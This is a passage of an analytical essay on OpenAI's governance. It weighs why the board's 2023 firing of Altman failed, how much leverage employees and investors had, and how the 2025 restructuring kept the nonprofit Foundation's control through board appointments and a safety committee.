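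But Sutskever changed sides even though he had written the document himself. *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he backed Altman's return after Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff and most of them threatened to quit. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the court. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he called the move a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. Murati also had doubts about Altman, but she was trying to rehire him within two days of the firing.

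So two people who knew much of the case against Altman still decided that OpenAI needed him back. This makes it doubtful that publishing the evidence would have saved the board. It is still possible, because both were responding to a revolt that might have been smaller if the board had explained the firing better.

Sutskever's change of sides is also weak evidence against Levine, since the pressure Levine described caused it. With Altman and Brockman gone, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still outvote Sutskever three to one. They lost the only director who worked with the staff every day, which must have made their position much harder to defend, but they kept the legal power to hold out. Levine's account explains why they did not use that power, and their silence helps explain why so many employees joined the revolt.

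### Money and staff

The order of events gives some reason to think that the employees mattered more than the investors. Investors began lobbying almost at once. Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft and Thrive Capital wanted Altman back, and The Verge reported on Saturday 18 November that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but had then let a deadline pass. On Sunday they appointed Shear instead. The directors had wavered under pressure from investors and senior managers, but they agreed to Altman's return only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

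This suggests that investors' lobbying was not enough. It does not show that the employees could have won without Microsoft, because Nadella had announced jobs for Altman and his colleagues before the employees' letter came out. The directors never faced a threat of mass resignation from staff who had nowhere obvious to go. Sutskever's explanation also cites Microsoft's offer together with the employees' threat, and he is the only director they are known to have persuaded.

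The employees' equity makes it even harder to separate the two, as Sutskever's case shows. By 2026 his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Musk's lawyers cited his financial interest when they asked the judge, unsuccessfully, to let them treat him as a hostile witness. But he had voted for a firing that put the company's value at risk, so money is unlikely to have been his only motive.

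The three directors who held out longest were the only ones with no equity and the only ones who did not work at OpenAI. Their resistance can therefore be cited as evidence either that shareholders' interests decided the matter or that loyalty to colleagues did.

The investors may have had more say in choosing the new board. Bloomberg News reported during the negotiations that they had drawn up a list of possible directors. The list reportedly included Bret Taylor, who became chairman. If the report is right, the investors helped choose who would make future decisions, as well as blocking one they disliked. They still needed the old directors' agreement to appoint Taylor.

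### The nonprofit's formal control after 2023

Weissman's advocacy letter for Public Citizen quoted Levine's line about Microsoft and the board, and asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether the for-profit company now controlled the nonprofit. If it did, Weissman argued, OpenAI Inc. was no longer serving its charitable purpose, and the state should dissolve it and transfer its assets to another charity. This legal accusation went well beyond Levine's conclusion about who had the leverage in a particular dispute, because Weissman needed to show that the charity had stopped directing its own business.

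The letter also contains a good argument that formal control still had value. The nonprofit had reported assets of only about $18.5 million, but Weissman thought its legal power over an $86 billion company was worth far more. If OpenAI became an ordinary business, he wrote, the charity should receive a premium for giving up that power. He cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that had to give more than $3.2 billion to charitable foundations when it converted to a for-profit company. If investors would have to pay a price like that to buy out the nonprofit's control, the control was real, even if the directors had failed to use it well.

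Levine himself went on describing the nonprofit as the body in control. On 21 October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to become a conventional for-profit company, Levine (2024), in *Who Owns OpenAI?*, worked through a Wall Street Journal account of how the existing contracts divided its profits. Microsoft, which had invested $13.75 billion, would get:

- nothing from the first $194 million of profit, which went to earlier investors;
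- 75% of the next $17.3 billion;
- 49% of further profits until it reached its cap, while 2% went to "the nonprofit organization that controls OpenAI";
- nothing above the cap, where all the profit went to the nonprofit.

Levine did not know the cap on Microsoft's return, so for illustration he assumed it was ten times Microsoft's investment. Microsoft would reach that cap once OpenAI's total profits came to about $272 billion. Although the nonprofit controlled the whole company, on those numbers it would get less than $3 billion if OpenAI earned $157 billion over its lifetime. It would get more than $730 billion if OpenAI earned $1 trillion.

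The same column quotes the Journal's report that Microsoft and OpenAI still had to settle what governance rights Microsoft would have. Microsoft had shown in 2023 how much it could do without such rights, but they were evidently still worth bargaining over, perhaps because a contractual right is more reliable than influence that depends on a threatened walkout.

Levine began his column of 6 May 2025, *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, by again describing a nonprofit "that currently controls OpenAI". The day before, OpenAI had dropped its plan to end that control. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, Taylor said the board decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and holding talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would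 have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little real control over the business.

This is the best evidence that formal control still mattered. In November 2023 only the directors were trying to enforce the nonprofit's rights, and they depended on OpenAI's staff and investors. The attorneys general had authority over OpenAI only because its parent was a charity, and staff and investors could not remove that authority by resigning or withholding computing power. Taylor cited both attorneys general in explaining the change of plan, though he also credited civic leaders, and his wording leaves it unclear how hard the attorneys general pushed.

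The investors still got much of what they wanted, because the new plan removed the cap on their profits. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said better access to capital would make mergers and other normal corporate activities easier. The need for future funding, which Levine had stressed, therefore helped change who would receive the profits, while the nonprofit kept its right to choose the directors.

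OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, then worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI. The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million. A tax filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of that year, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares, the New York Times reported in an article quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is the latest reported figure, and the value has almost certainly risen since.

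Whether the Foundation got a good deal depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. With Levine's assumed cap, and leaving the warrant aside, 26% of the profits is worth more than the old arrangement until lifetime profits reach about $360 billion. At $1 trillion, the Foundation would get $260 billion, compared with more than $730 billion under the old arrangement. thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* uses Levine's $272 billion figure to argue that the nonprofit lost a vast sum. The nonprofit would indeed lose money if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, but the amount is uncertain because Levine did not know the real cap and offered the figure as an illustration.

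The Foundation's control no longer depends on how much of the company it owns. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of a campaign coalition, explain in their opinion piece *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation holds a special Class N share. This share gives it almost complete power over who sits on the company's board, even if it sells all its ordinary stock. They also report that California made its approval conditional on binding commitments and that the attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

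Critics had worried that choosing directors would give the nonprofit much less power than running the business. In 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, an interview with the critic Tyler Whitmer about the May 2025 plan, the objection is that the nonprofit would lose its "hand on the lever" and only help decide who held it. The company's directors would also have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests. The final terms partly address this. Under a memorandum with California, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. Normally, however, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

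The overlap between the two boards is a harder problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, counted 11 Foundation directors in October 2026, nine of whom were also directors of the company. If the Foundation considered replacing the company's board, most of its directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves. Aprill thought the final settlement protected the nonprofit better than the earlier proposals, but said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

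The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined its board and the committee in September 2026, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The 2025 terms required a second such director within a year, and the campaigners complain that OpenAI made the appointment only about six weeks before the deadline.

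Kolter and Christiano's independence matters most on the committee, where they can press for a halt to a release without any duty to the company's shareholders. They have much less power over who runs OpenAI. In 2023 the three outside directors needed one more vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever supplied it. If removing him now took a simple majority of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes from the other nine, who include Altman and all sit on the company's board as well.
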